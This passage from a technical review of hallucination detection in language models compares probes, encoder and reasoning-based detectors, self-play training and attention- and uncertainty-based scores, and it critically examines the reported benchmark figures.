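They tried two penalties, the language-modelling loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The first keeps the model good at predicting text. The second measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. If the adapted model gives token v probability q(v) and the original gives it r(v), the divergence at that position is the sum of q(v) × ln(q(v)/r(v)) over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The KL penalty directly penalises drift from the original model's behaviour, whereas the language-modelling loss can fall even as the model drifts, because the model may be getting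 better at predicting the training text.

### Results on LongFact

The main probes were built on the two Llama models and trained on about 25,000 labelled responses. About 22,000 of these were the web-labelled long answers from all five models, and 3,000 were short answers to trivia questions. The test below uses each Llama model's own answers to 1,000 LongFact prompts that were not in the training data.

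Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many tokens. Semantic entropy takes much more computation. For each entity, the generator writes ten alternative continuations of the text that precedes it. GPT-4.1 then groups those that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy over the groups.

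| Method | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC, Llama 3.3 70B | Recall at 10% false positives, 8B | Recall at 10% false positives, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

At the same false positive rate, the LoRA probe on the larger model found 72% of the hallucinated entities, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. LoRA probes also worked across model families, reaching AUCs between 0.87 and 0.89 on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B after training on only 2,000 of each model's own answers. Performance was similar for names, dates and the other common types of entity.

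The uncertainty measures were not trained on the labels, so a better control is a method that uses the same labels without a probe. To build one, Obeso and colleagues first asked the generator, in a follow-up question, whether a given sentence from its answer contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. They then used labelled sentences and LoRA adapters to fine-tune the models to answer this question, which barely improved performance. The LoRA probes did better on the same sentence-level task.

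This suggests that the probes' advantage comes from more than supervision. One possible reason is that the signal is strongest at the wrong token, where a probe can detect it, and has faded by the time the model answers a question about the whole sentence. But the models had to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, and might have done better if they had reasoned first.

### Whose hidden states?

These results show that hidden states carry a signal, but they are weaker evidence that the signal comes from the act of fabricating. The 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote about 9,000 of the 25,000 training responses. For the other 16,000, the probe trained on the hidden states Llama computed while reading another model's text. If the signal arose only when a model fabricated something itself, this extra data should have been of little use.

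*Grounding Probes* (2026) goes further and uses the hidden states of a separate observer model, concluding that detection from hidden states doesn't require the generator's own. It doesn't test a probe on the generator's states under the same conditions, which would show what those states add. The observer may simply be responding to a conflict between a statement and what it has learned, or to an unfamiliar entity. Whatever that comparison would show, using the generator has a practical advantage, because its hidden states are already available, while an observer has to process the whole text again.

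### What the adapters do to the generator

Obeso and colleagues measured the side effects of LoRA probes on the smaller Llama model. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared the adapted model's answers with the original's, so 50% means equal quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | LongFact AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
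| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

A KL penalty with λ = 0.5 is clearly the best of these settings for a LoRA probe, because it removes nearly all of the damage and lowers AUC by 0.004. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0046 means that the adapters shift at most about 5% of the next-token probability at an average position, compared with at most 23% without the penalty.

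The 52.8% win rate is not good evidence that the adapters improved the model. When λ was 0.9999, which should barely change the generator, the win rate was 46.3%, so differences of a few points in either direction are probably noise.

The LoRA score of 0.89 in the LongFact results comes from the default setting, a language-modelling penalty with λ = 0.01. With those adapters switched on, the smaller Llama lost about two thirds of its comparisons with the original. To keep that exact probe, one could generate text with the original model and run the adapted copy alongside it, but this would require a second pass through the network. It is better to use the KL penalty and accept a score of 0.890.

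Some of the changes in behaviour may be welcome, since the adapted models became more cautious in a few examples with a weak penalty and the probe at the last layer. When asked to name a referee, the larger Llama confidently gave a wrong name. The adapted version also gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. Obeso and colleagues present this effect as anecdotal, and it didn't occur with the probe at its usual layer.

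### Probes with coarser labels

In 2025, Jiatong Han and colleagues trained probes to classify whole claims instead of tokens. They worked with models of up to 405 billion parameters and needed up to 100 times less compute than methods that sample many answers, which shows that the approach is practical well beyond 70 billion parameters. A claim-level probe is better suited to false relations, since the relation is part of the claim it classifies. But it can't show which word is wrong, and it can't classify a claim until the claim is complete. Its scores aren't comparable with the entity scores above.

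Another shortcut is to train a probe to score tokens without token labels. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Sing Team at Ant Group, describes probes for 29 open models that score every token for hallucination risk, although most of the available training data only labels whole responses. Each token takes its response's label. The tokens have nearly equal weight at first, but as the probe's scores spread out, the high-scoring tokens get more weight. In a response with an error, this keeps the label from raising the scores of a harmless opening sentence. In a correct response, it concentrates the correction on the tokens that the probe has wrongly flagged.

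This resembles the shift from the token-wise loss to the span-max loss, with the whole response as one span. It is much cheaper than labelling by web search, and the team measured less than 0.5% extra serving cost. However, the labels don't show where an error is, so a word could get a high score just because it is common in bad answers. The streaming benchmark in *SingProbe Technical Report* tests detection of unsafe content, not hallucinations.

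### Does a nonlinear probe do better?

A linear probe scores a token by taking a weighted sum of the hidden state's components, so it can't learn to flag a token only when exactly one of two components is high. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the weighted sum with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can learn such combinations. On LongFact answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, they report an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. Recall at 10% false positives rose only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.702, and on medical questions the linear probe had the higher AUC.

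These numbers don't establish that nonlinearity helps. In all eight probe results, the AUC equals the accuracy to four decimal places. AUC and accuracy measure different things, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other. If the figures are accuracies, they are weak evidence of how well either probe finds rare errors.

Liang and Wang also introduced a new training loss along with the MLP, and they don't show that the linear probe was trained with it. Removing the loss's main component, which gives more weight to hard examples, lowered AUC by 0.372, about seven times the reported gain from the MLP. They describe the generator as frozen, and a frozen model's output can't drift, so removing their KL penalty should have had no effect, but it lowered AUC by 0.023. Either adapters were changing the model, or results vary by about that much from run to run.

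Fairer comparisons exist, though none tests exactly this question. The pooling probe of CH-Wang and colleagues beat their linear probe by at most 0.02 in F1 when both used a single layer. Itkin gave several classifiers the same 33 features for each token, drawn from the text and from outside models. The AUC was 0.730 for a linear classifier, 0.765 for an MLP, and 0.840 for a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence. So nonlinearity helped a little and context helped much more. But a hidden state already contains information about the preceding text, so a probe may gain less from extra context. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses more elaborate probes. A small transformer finds where each entity starts and ends, and an attention-based classifier judges it.

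The most informative comparison so far may be between the linear and LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues. LoRA added about 0.04 to the AUC on both Llama models, so a weighted sum of the original hidden states misses some useful information. An MLP on the same states might recover part of that gain without changing the generator. To test this, someone would have to train linear and MLP probes with the same data, layer and loss, and repeat each run several times.

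### Relational errors and reliability

Obeso and colleagues concede that their labels capture false relations between real entities only when the labeller happens to mark a whole phrase. Their training also doesn't directly target faulty reasoning or text that contradicts a supplied document.

They also consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. Besides raising false alarms, a probe with 72% recall misses more than a quarter of the errors. If its misses are independent, it would catch all the errors in a medical answer with four false entities only 27% of the time, so a doctor who checked only the flagged details would usually miss at least one.

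## Second view: a separate model should check the text

A probe needs the generator's hidden states, which companies don't provide for closed models such as GPT-4. A separate model needs only the text and, often, a source document to compare it with. Itkin's detector uses features that outside models compute from the text, so it also works on closed models, as Itkin points out.

A separate reader may also catch errors that a probe can't. Suppose the generator of the Elna Marsk biography had learned from a bad web page that she was born in 1931. Its hidden states might look the same as they do for a correct fact, but a reader with a reliable source would still find the error. A reader without a source could find it only if it had learned the right year from other data, and two language models can easily share a mistake because they train on much of the same web text. The case for a separate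 reader is therefore strongest when it has a source, and most of the detectors below check an answer against one.

### How LettuceDetect labels each token

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, fine-tuned ModernBERT for this task. ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and computes a vector for each token but doesn't generate text. The larger of their two versions has about 395 million parameters, making it much smaller than most generators. LettuceDetect works in four steps.

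1. **Join the texts.** The system puts the source, the question and the answer into one sequence, with a marker between them. The original BERT encoder could read only 512 tokens. ModernBERT can read 8,192, of which Kovács and Recski used 4,096. The examples in RAGTruth, the human-labelled dataset they trained on, average 801 tokens, and the longest has 2,632.
2. **Encode them together.** Attention passes information between tokens in both directions, so the vector for a word in the answer can reflect the source, the question and the rest of the answer.
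3. **Classify the answer tokens.** A final layer turns each answer token's vector into a probability that the source doesn't support it.
4. **Merge the flags.** Neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 become one span.

During training, only the answer tokens have labels, so the source and question tokens don't count towards the loss. The encoder still learns to use them because it can't predict the labels well without them.

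One RAGTruth example shows why the source and the answer have to be read together. In the source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. In the answer, it splits the "highest 75%", a phrase the annotator marked as a conflict. A search for new words would miss this error because "highest" and "75%" both appear in the source, though not as a phrase.

On the RAGTruth test set, LettuceDetect's larger model has a span F1 of 58.9%, measured by character overlap, with 64.9% precision and 54.0% recall. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same dataset reached an F1 of 52.7%, and a prompted GPT-4 Turbo reached 28.3%. LettuceDetect's recall is much lower on news summaries (35.5%) than on answers to questions (62.1%). LettuceDetect can check 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU.

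### Later versions

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes later versions of LettuceDetect for seven languages and adds Danish and Icelandic, using wrong answers that a language model wrote on request.

Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, extended it to program code, the output of software tools, and structured documents. They planted small errors in correct answers to build 74,285 new examples, and combined these with RAGTruth and PsiloQA. They trained a new 307-million-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes out a list of the unsupported spans. On the whole test set, the Qwen model has a span F1 of 68.9% and the encoder 64.2%.

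On answers that contain code, the original LettuceDetect reached only 17%, while the new Qwen model reached 60%. Large general models reached at most 22%. They tended to flag correct code as unsupported because it wasn't in the existing files, even though the user had asked for new code.

But the Qwen model's span F1 on RAGTruth is 57.4%, slightly below that of the 2025 encoder. It scores much higher on the new document sources, including 86.6% on software documentation and 81.7% on Wikipedia. The errors in those sources are planted, which usually makes them easier to find. The rise from 58.9% to 68.9% therefore comes from the change in test set.

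### HaluGate: a filter, a token classifier and an entailment check

In December 2025, the developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, added a similar classifier to HaluGate, a system that checks answers before users see them. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate as a sequence of three models, all built on ModernBERT.

The first model classifies each prompt by whether its answer will need checking. It flags "When was Einstein born?" but not a request for a poem. This filter is 96.4% accurate and takes about 12 milliseconds. vLLM reports a 72.2% efficiency gain when about 35% of prompts need no check. If all prompts took the same amount of work, skipping 35% of them would save at most 35% of the work, so the larger figure must depend on something else.

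For the remaining prompts, a token classifier in the style of LettuceDetect compares the answer with what the generator's tools returned, such as a database record. Suppose a tool returns 1887–1889 as the Eiffel Tower's construction dates and 330 metres as its height, but the generator writes that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. The classifier flags "1950" and "500 metres". Its threshold is 0.8, so it flags fewer tokens than it would at 0.5.

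The last model performs natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another. It compares each flagged span with the source. HaluGate drops the flag if the source entails the span, reports an error if the source contradicts it, and reports the span as unverifiable if the source does neither.

| Stage | Median delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 12 ms | 28 ms |
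| Extracting tool results | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Token classifier | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Entailment check | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

The totals are sums of the rows, so they are estimates of the overall delay. They also seem to be based on a short source, because vLLM reports that token detection takes about 125 milliseconds with a 4,000-token source and 365 with a 16,000-token one. Token detection is still fast compared with the 2 to 5 seconds it reports for asking GPT-4 to judge an answer.

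Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. By itself, the token classifier has a token F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinated tokens, and a third of its flags are false. The entailment check can remove false flags but can't add missing ones. Even if it removed every false flag and kept every correct one, F1 would rise only to about 70%, because recall would still be a little over 50%. vLLM doesn't give a score for the full sequence of checks.

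### Detectors that write out the wrong spans

An encoder has to label every token in one pass, but a generative detector can first reason in writing, checking the answer statement by statement, and then list the unsupported spans. The system finds each span by searching for its text in the answer.

Reasoning helps general models not trained for this task. Huang and Lane found that it raised span F1 from 42.5% to 49.8% for GPT-5-mini and from 29.8% to 44.2% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, the main benefit was fewer false alarms. Its average score rose from 13% to 67% on texts without any hallucination, but only from 28% to 39% on texts that contained one.

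*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason when detecting hallucinated spans. In the method, RL4HS, the model makes several attempts at each example. The reward for each attempt is the span F1 between the spans the model lists and the human labels, or 1 if both lists are empty. Training then makes the better attempts more likely.

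The amount by which training raises or lowers an attempt's probability depends on its advantage. Under a standard method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), this is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Su and colleagues found that this taught the model to return an empty list too often. On a correct answer, an empty list always earns the full reward of 1. On a hallucinated answer, the model earns a reward only if it finds the right words, since a list of wrong ones earns 0, the same as an empty list. Flagging is therefore riskier. During training, precision stayed high while recall fell.

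Lowering the reward for a correct empty list doesn't help. Suppose two of four attempts on a correct answer return an empty list and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the reward for an empty list is 0.5 instead, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. Su and colleagues therefore multiplied the advantages by 0.5 after this calculation, but only for correct answers. In their 7-billion-parameter model, this raised recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%. Span F1 rose from 54.2% to 55.9%.

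The same model reached 50.1% with ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, reached 55.4% with fine-tuning and 58.3% with RL4HS, so reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller at that size.

*SOPO* adds a teacher, a larger model, to this kind of training. When the detector does badly, the teacher comments on its reasoning and asks a guiding question without revealing the answer, and the detector tries again. The resulting 4-billion-parameter detector works without the teacher and has the highest span F1 in the table below, which shows RAGTruth results in percent.

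| Detector | Summaries | Questions | Business descriptions | All | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, 0.4B | 44.6 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 64.9 | 54.0 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 57.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 56.3 |
| *SOPO*, 4B | 55.7 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 30.7 | 71.1 |
| o3, prompt only | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 51.8 | 43.8 | 63.2 |

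LettuceDetect, a small encoder, looks equal to RL4HS on the overall score, though RL4HS has about 35 times as many parameters. But that score gives more weight to tasks with more hallucinated text. If all three tasks counted equally, RL4HS would lead 58.3% to 56.4% because it is much better on summaries, though LettuceDetect is clearly better on questions.

Part of the progress since RL4HS comes from better base models. *SOPO* trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with both older methods, scoring 60.2% with plain GRPO and 60.4% with reduced advantages. Both scores are higher than that of the 14-billion-parameter RL4HS. The reduced advantages again raised recall and lowered precision, so they seem to change the balance between the two more than they improve detection.

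GPT-5's low precision is harder to interpret because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, so some of its apparent false alarms are probably real errors. Detectors trained on RAGTruth have also learned those annotators' conventions, which probably accounts for part of their lead over GPT-5.

It is also unclear how much of the written reasoning is sound. Su and colleagues give an example in which their trained model correctly flags "catering services" in a restaurant description, because the source doesn't mention them. They present the model's reasoning as genuine, but it describes the phrase as a possible typing error and includes no systematic check of the source. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues found that such detectors' mistakes are strongly associated with reasoning that doesn't explicitly cite evidence from the source.

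Reasoning is also slow. During training, the *SOPO* detector generated about 1,700 tokens per attempt, more than twice the length of an average RAGTruth example. LettuceDetect, an encoder, processes the example once and generates no text. For live use, the encoder is the better choice unless the extra few points of F1 matter more than the delay. The delay matters less when checking a document archive overnight.

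### Hallucination Self-Play

Human labels limit how far such training can go. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, therefore trained a second model to produce new examples. They started with two copies of the same base model, one as the detector and the other as the hallucination writer. The writer receives a question and some documents and writes an answer that the documents don't support.

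The detector makes ten attempts to catch each of the writer's answers. If it catches the answer in a share *a* of them, the writer's reward is 1 − *a*, except that the reward is 0 if the detector never catches it. An answer that the detector catches once therefore gets a reward of 0.9, and one that it catches every time gets 0.

A writer could get a high reward by giving correct answers, which the detector would rarely flag. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues give the reward only if the answer leaves out the known correct answer or names an entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents. Refusals and empty phrases get a reward of −1. Nine of ten sampled answers contained a hallucination with all the safeguards in place, compared with none of ten when they removed the condition on rewards.

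The detector then trains on the invented answers, mixed with faithful ones. Its reward is 1 if it correctly judges whether the whole answer contains a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The two models take turns, so the examples get harder as the detector improves.

On RAGTruth, one round of self-play raised the F1 of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter detector from 78.9% to 80.5%. A version that writes out its reasoning scored 67.4% before self-play, and 72.9%, 73.8% and 74.3% after one, two and three rounds. Reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's human labels, without self-play, reached 70.1%. The third-round score is close to GPT-4o's 74.5%, but the detector without reasoning is better than both. These scores are for whole responses, so they aren't comparable with the span scores above.

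Updating the writer seems to matter. On another collection of faithfulness tests, a 4-billion-parameter detector rose from 82.5% to 84.4% after two rounds with an updated writer. When the writer stayed the same, the detector reached 83.3% after the first round and then fell to 73.6%.

The method has two weaknesses for locating hallucinated words. The detector lists spans, but during self-play it earns the full reward for flagging any words in a hallucinated answer, even if the error is elsewhere. Yang and colleagues don't report a span score, so self-play may have made the detector better or worse at locating errors. The writer also gets no reward for an error that the detector never catches, which keeps out many mislabelled examples but also steers training away from the kinds of error the detector misses.

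### TokenHD: finding errors in reasoning

A mathematical solution usually has no source document to contradict, so the reader has to notice that a step doesn't follow or that a sum is wrong. Min and colleagues trained detectors for this task, called TokenHD, that range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The detectors score each token and write no reasoning.

The training data came from GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, about 49,000 after filtering. Four critic models (an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) then copied out the fragments of each solution they judged wrong. Each critic checked a solution several times, and a token's score from that critic is the share of checks in which the critic marked it as wrong.

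The critics often changed a formula or a line break when they copied a fragment, so only 64% of the fragments matched the original text exactly. Min and colleagues had o4-mini correct the others in up to three rounds, which raised the share to 98%. For the DeepSeek model, it rose from 27% to 96%.

Averaging the four critics would give a weak critic as much influence as a strong one. Instead, Min and colleagues chose a weight for each critic using a small validation set with reference labels. The weights add up to 1 and minimise the average of

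(reference score − weighted sum of the critics' scores)²

over the tokens. Suppose that o4-mini has a weight of 0.5, GPT-4.1 has 0.3 and the other two share the remaining 0.2. If only o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mark a token, its score is 0.8, compared with 0.5 under a plain average.

Measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3, the plain average of all four critics had a token F1 of 60.2% on hallucinated solutions, and the weighted sum had 78.2%. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini alone, with suitable weights, reached 78.8%, so the two weaker critics did not measurably improve the labels once the weights were right.

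Since hallucinated tokens are rare even in these solutions, Min and colleagues give them more weight in the loss, much as Obeso and colleagues did with tokens inside labelled spans. If 5% of a solution's tokens are hallucinated, the loss on those tokens has a weight of 0.95 and the loss on correct tokens has a weight of 0.05, so one hallucinated token counts as much as 19 correct ones.

GPT-5 and o3 also labelled the test solutions. The table shows token F1 on solutions with an error, and the share of tokens in correct solutions that each detector left unflagged. Math-500 contains competition problems, and the olympiad problems are harder.

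| Detector | F1, Math-500 | Unflagged, Math-500 | F1, olympiad | Unflagged, olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 9.9 | 98.9 | 8.4 | 98.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 99.8 | 52.5 | 99.6 |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9 | 70.3 | 99.8 |
| TokenHD, 0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 93.2 |
| TokenHD, 1.7B | 64.4 | 98.1 | 65.6 | 96.7 |
| TokenHD, 4B | 64.6 | 98.1 | 67.0 | 96.5 |
| TokenHD, 8B | 64.6 | 98.7 | 68.5 | 97.6 |

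The smallest TokenHD detector has an F1 of 63.6 on hallucinated Math-500 solutions, compared with 55.1 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size. But in correct solutions, the detector flags 5.2% of tokens, while QwQ-32B flags 0.2%. In a 400-token solution, that is about 21 false flags instead of one. If most solutions are correct, a user might reasonably prefer QwQ-32B despite its lower F1.

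Using a larger detector mainly reduces these false flags. Increasing its size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises F1 on Math-500 by only about 1 point, but lowers the share of flagged tokens in correct solutions from 5.2% to 1.3%. On the olympiad problems, F1 rises by 3.5 points. More training data of the same kind would probably help little, since the gains slowed sharply after about half of the training set.

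The comparison also favours TokenHD somewhat. Min and colleagues chose the critics' weights to match reference labels from GPT-5 and o3, which also labelled the test data. TokenHD could therefore learn how much of a faulty equation these two models tend to mark, while QwQ-32B had no such training. Human raters gave the mathematics and science labels an average of 4.63 out of 5, which suggests that the labels are mostly sound. However, the raters had help from another language model and judged existing marks instead of making their own.

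Min and colleagues also tested TokenHD on other generators and on program code, with mixed results.

### When the source is missing or the text is unfinished

Without a source, a checking model depends on its own knowledge and reasoning. TokenHD can find a wrong sum this way, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters is unlikely to catch a false claim about where an obscure chemist studied. When a factual question comes without tool results, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified instead of trying to check it.

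An incomplete source causes the opposite problem by making true statements look unsupported. Kovács and colleagues ran into this with code, where a correct answer often uses a function defined in a different file. Without that file, a detector can't distinguish the real function from an invented one, so the team had to add the missing definitions to the source before the labels made sense.

Bidirectional encoders such as LettuceDetect also have trouble checking text as it is being written, because they were trained to judge each word partly from the words after it, which don't exist yet. Each new token can also change the scores of all the earlier ones, so the encoder must reread everything. For a 600-token source and question and a 200-token answer, rerunning it after every token means processing about 140,000 tokens, instead of 800 for one check at the end. Rerunning it after each of ten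 equal sentences would reduce this to 7,100, but an error early in a sentence would go unflagged until the sentence was complete.

A detector that reads only from left to right avoids this, because later words can't change its earlier scores. *LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) describes one with 68 million parameters. On unfinished text, it had an F1 of 38.9%, compared with 35.6% for the smaller LettuceDetect model. Both scores are low, perhaps partly because RAGTruth's annotators judged complete answers. They may have marked some words as wrong only because of what came later, which neither detector could see when scoring those words.

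## Third view: attention and token uncertainty carry the signal

The third view is that token probabilities and attention weights already show where a model is inventing, because it spreads its probability over several candidate words or puts little attention on its source. Token probabilities need no labels and are available as soon as the model picks a word. Attention weights need only a small classifier trained on one or two thousand labelled answers, while probes and checking models usually learn from thousands.

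Reading attention weights slows generation, however, because fast attention software doesn't store the full table of weights, so the generator has to run slower code. The monitor in *LEMON*, which reads attention maps during generation, added a total overhead of 6% to 8% of generation time on Llama 2 13B. Running the detector itself accounted for only a small part of that.

### Entropy and perplexity of a single token

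If the generator gave its chosen token a probability of p, the token's perplexity is 1/p. Many researchers use the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, which ranks tokens in the same order. Entropy takes the whole vocabulary into account:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every possible next token v.

Here are two invented positions in the biography of Elna Marsk:

| Text so far | Next-token probabilities | Token written | Entropy | Perplexity |
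|---|---|---|---|---|
| She … | studied 0.25, read 0.25, took 0.25, pursued 0.25 | studied (correct) | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| … in Aarhus in 19 | 31 0.95, 34 0.05 | 31 (false) | 0.20 | 1.05 |

Both scores make the harmless verb look far more suspicious than the wrong year, because the generator spread its probability over several wordings but put nearly all of it on a false date.

### Five uncertainty scores on ChatGPT's biographies

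Yeh and colleagues tested five scores on their 157 biographies, which contain 18,785 labelled units. The labels come from FActScore, an earlier dataset that splits each biography into short statements with a verdict on each. GPT-4o mapped the verdicts onto the words, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. ChatGPT generated the biographies, but the researchers computed the scores by running 17 open models on the text, so the scores measure those models' uncertainty rather than ChatGPT's.

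Likelihood (−ln p) and entropy are the two basic scores. The other three try to correct for wording or context:

- Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) looks at the ten likeliest tokens at each position. It ignores those that neither agree with nor contradict the chosen one, and computes how much of the remaining probability agrees.
- SAR multiplies −ln p by the change in the sentence's meaning when the token is removed.
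- Focus gives a score of zero to every token that isn't a keyword. For keywords, it combines likelihood and entropy, adjusted for how common each word is. It then adds 0.9 times the average score of the earlier tokens, weighted by attention, so doubt about one name carries over to words that depend on it.

The results below are with Llama 3 8B as the reader. Precision, recall and F1 are at the threshold that gives the highest F1.

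| Score | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Since 15% of the units are hallucinated, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.26. CCP's best setting effectively does this, and likelihood and entropy score barely higher. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of reader model, and a larger model from the same family usually made almost no difference.

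Focus is clearly the best, but part of its lead probably comes from words that are easy to score. The labelled units include words such as "he" and "on", which count as correct, and Focus gives many of these words a score of zero by rule. This raises its AUC without helping it distinguish a true name from an invented one. On named entities it had a high false positive rate, flagging "American" and "A Bronx Tale" where both were accurate. SAR instead missed an error in a second mention of "Santa Cruz". Deleting "Santa" there hardly changes the meaning of the sentence, so SAR gave the name little weight.

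Likelihood also tracks hallucination poorly across positions in a sentence. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six, yet the reader models' uncertainty was highest at the start and fell as the sentence went on. Focus partly corrects this by carrying uncertainty forward to later tokens, but it also produces more false alarms near the end. Averaging over a unit's tokens may weaken the signal further, because entropy is most informative at the first token of a hallucinated span.

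A model's uncertainty may be more useful for detecting hallucinations in its own text than in text it didn't write. Entropy's AUC was above 0.7 on LongFact, where the Llama models scored their own answers, although the two tests also define entities differently.

This advantage doesn't carry over reliably to source-based tasks. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) scored individual tokens by the probabilities Llama 2 7B assigned them, and the AUC was 0.50 on answers to questions and 0.54 on news summaries. In *LEMON*, the average AUC over six generators on RAGTruth was 0.60. When a generator copies the wrong range of weeks from its source, as in the ultrasound example, it may well assign those tokens probabilities as high as if it had copied the right range.

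### Lookback Lens: attention on the source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, therefore used attention instead. For each attention head, they compared the weight on the source with the weight on the answer so far:

lookback ratio = S ÷ (S + G),

where S is the average weight per source token and G is the average weight per generated token. The averages matter because a source is often much longer than the answer. With averages, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of 0.5 whatever the two lengths are.

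Suppose the source has 200 tokens and the generator has written 50. A head puts 60% of its attention on the source and 40% on the answer. Then S is 0.60/200 = 0.003, G is 0.40/50 = 0.008, and the ratio is 0.003/0.011 = 0.27. The ratio is below 0.5 even though most of the attention is on the source. If the head put 90% of its attention on the source, the ratio would be 0.69.

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 ratios per token. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a span and passed the 1,024 averages to a linear classifier. GPT-4o labelled the spans in 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions. In a check of 70 summaries, human judgements matched GPT-4o's 97% of the time.

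When the classifier received the span boundaries in advance, its AUC was 0.91 on the answers and 0.89 on the summaries. A classifier that used hidden states from layer 28 scored 0.91 and 0.83. A live detector doesn't have the boundaries. Frasca and colleagues later tested the same features on individual tokens, with no text shared between the training and test sets, and the AUC fell to 0.72 on answers and 0.74 on summaries. Since they switched from spans to tokens and also changed the split, it isn't clear how much of the original score depended on repeated text.

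The classifier's weights also suggest that hallucination involves more than neglecting the source. For some heads, more attention to the source predicted a correct span, but for others it predicted a hallucination. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.75 with the 100 most positive heads, 0.74 with the 100 most negative, and 0.83 with the 100 whose weights were largest in either direction. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself, which would require attention to what the model has already written.

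Other attention patterns may help too. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, found that tokens in hallucinated responses tend to attend too much to themselves or to spread their attention thinly over earlier text, especially in the last layer. Their method classifies whole responses, so it doesn't locate the wrong words.

### ReDeEP: source against memory

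An attention weight shows where a head reads from, but later layers may not preserve that information. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used two scores for each token to try to measure what remains of the source and what the model adds from memory.

The **external context score** measures how closely the current token resembles the source tokens that an attention head attends to most. For each head, it averages the final-layer hidden states of the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention weight. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's final-layer hidden state.

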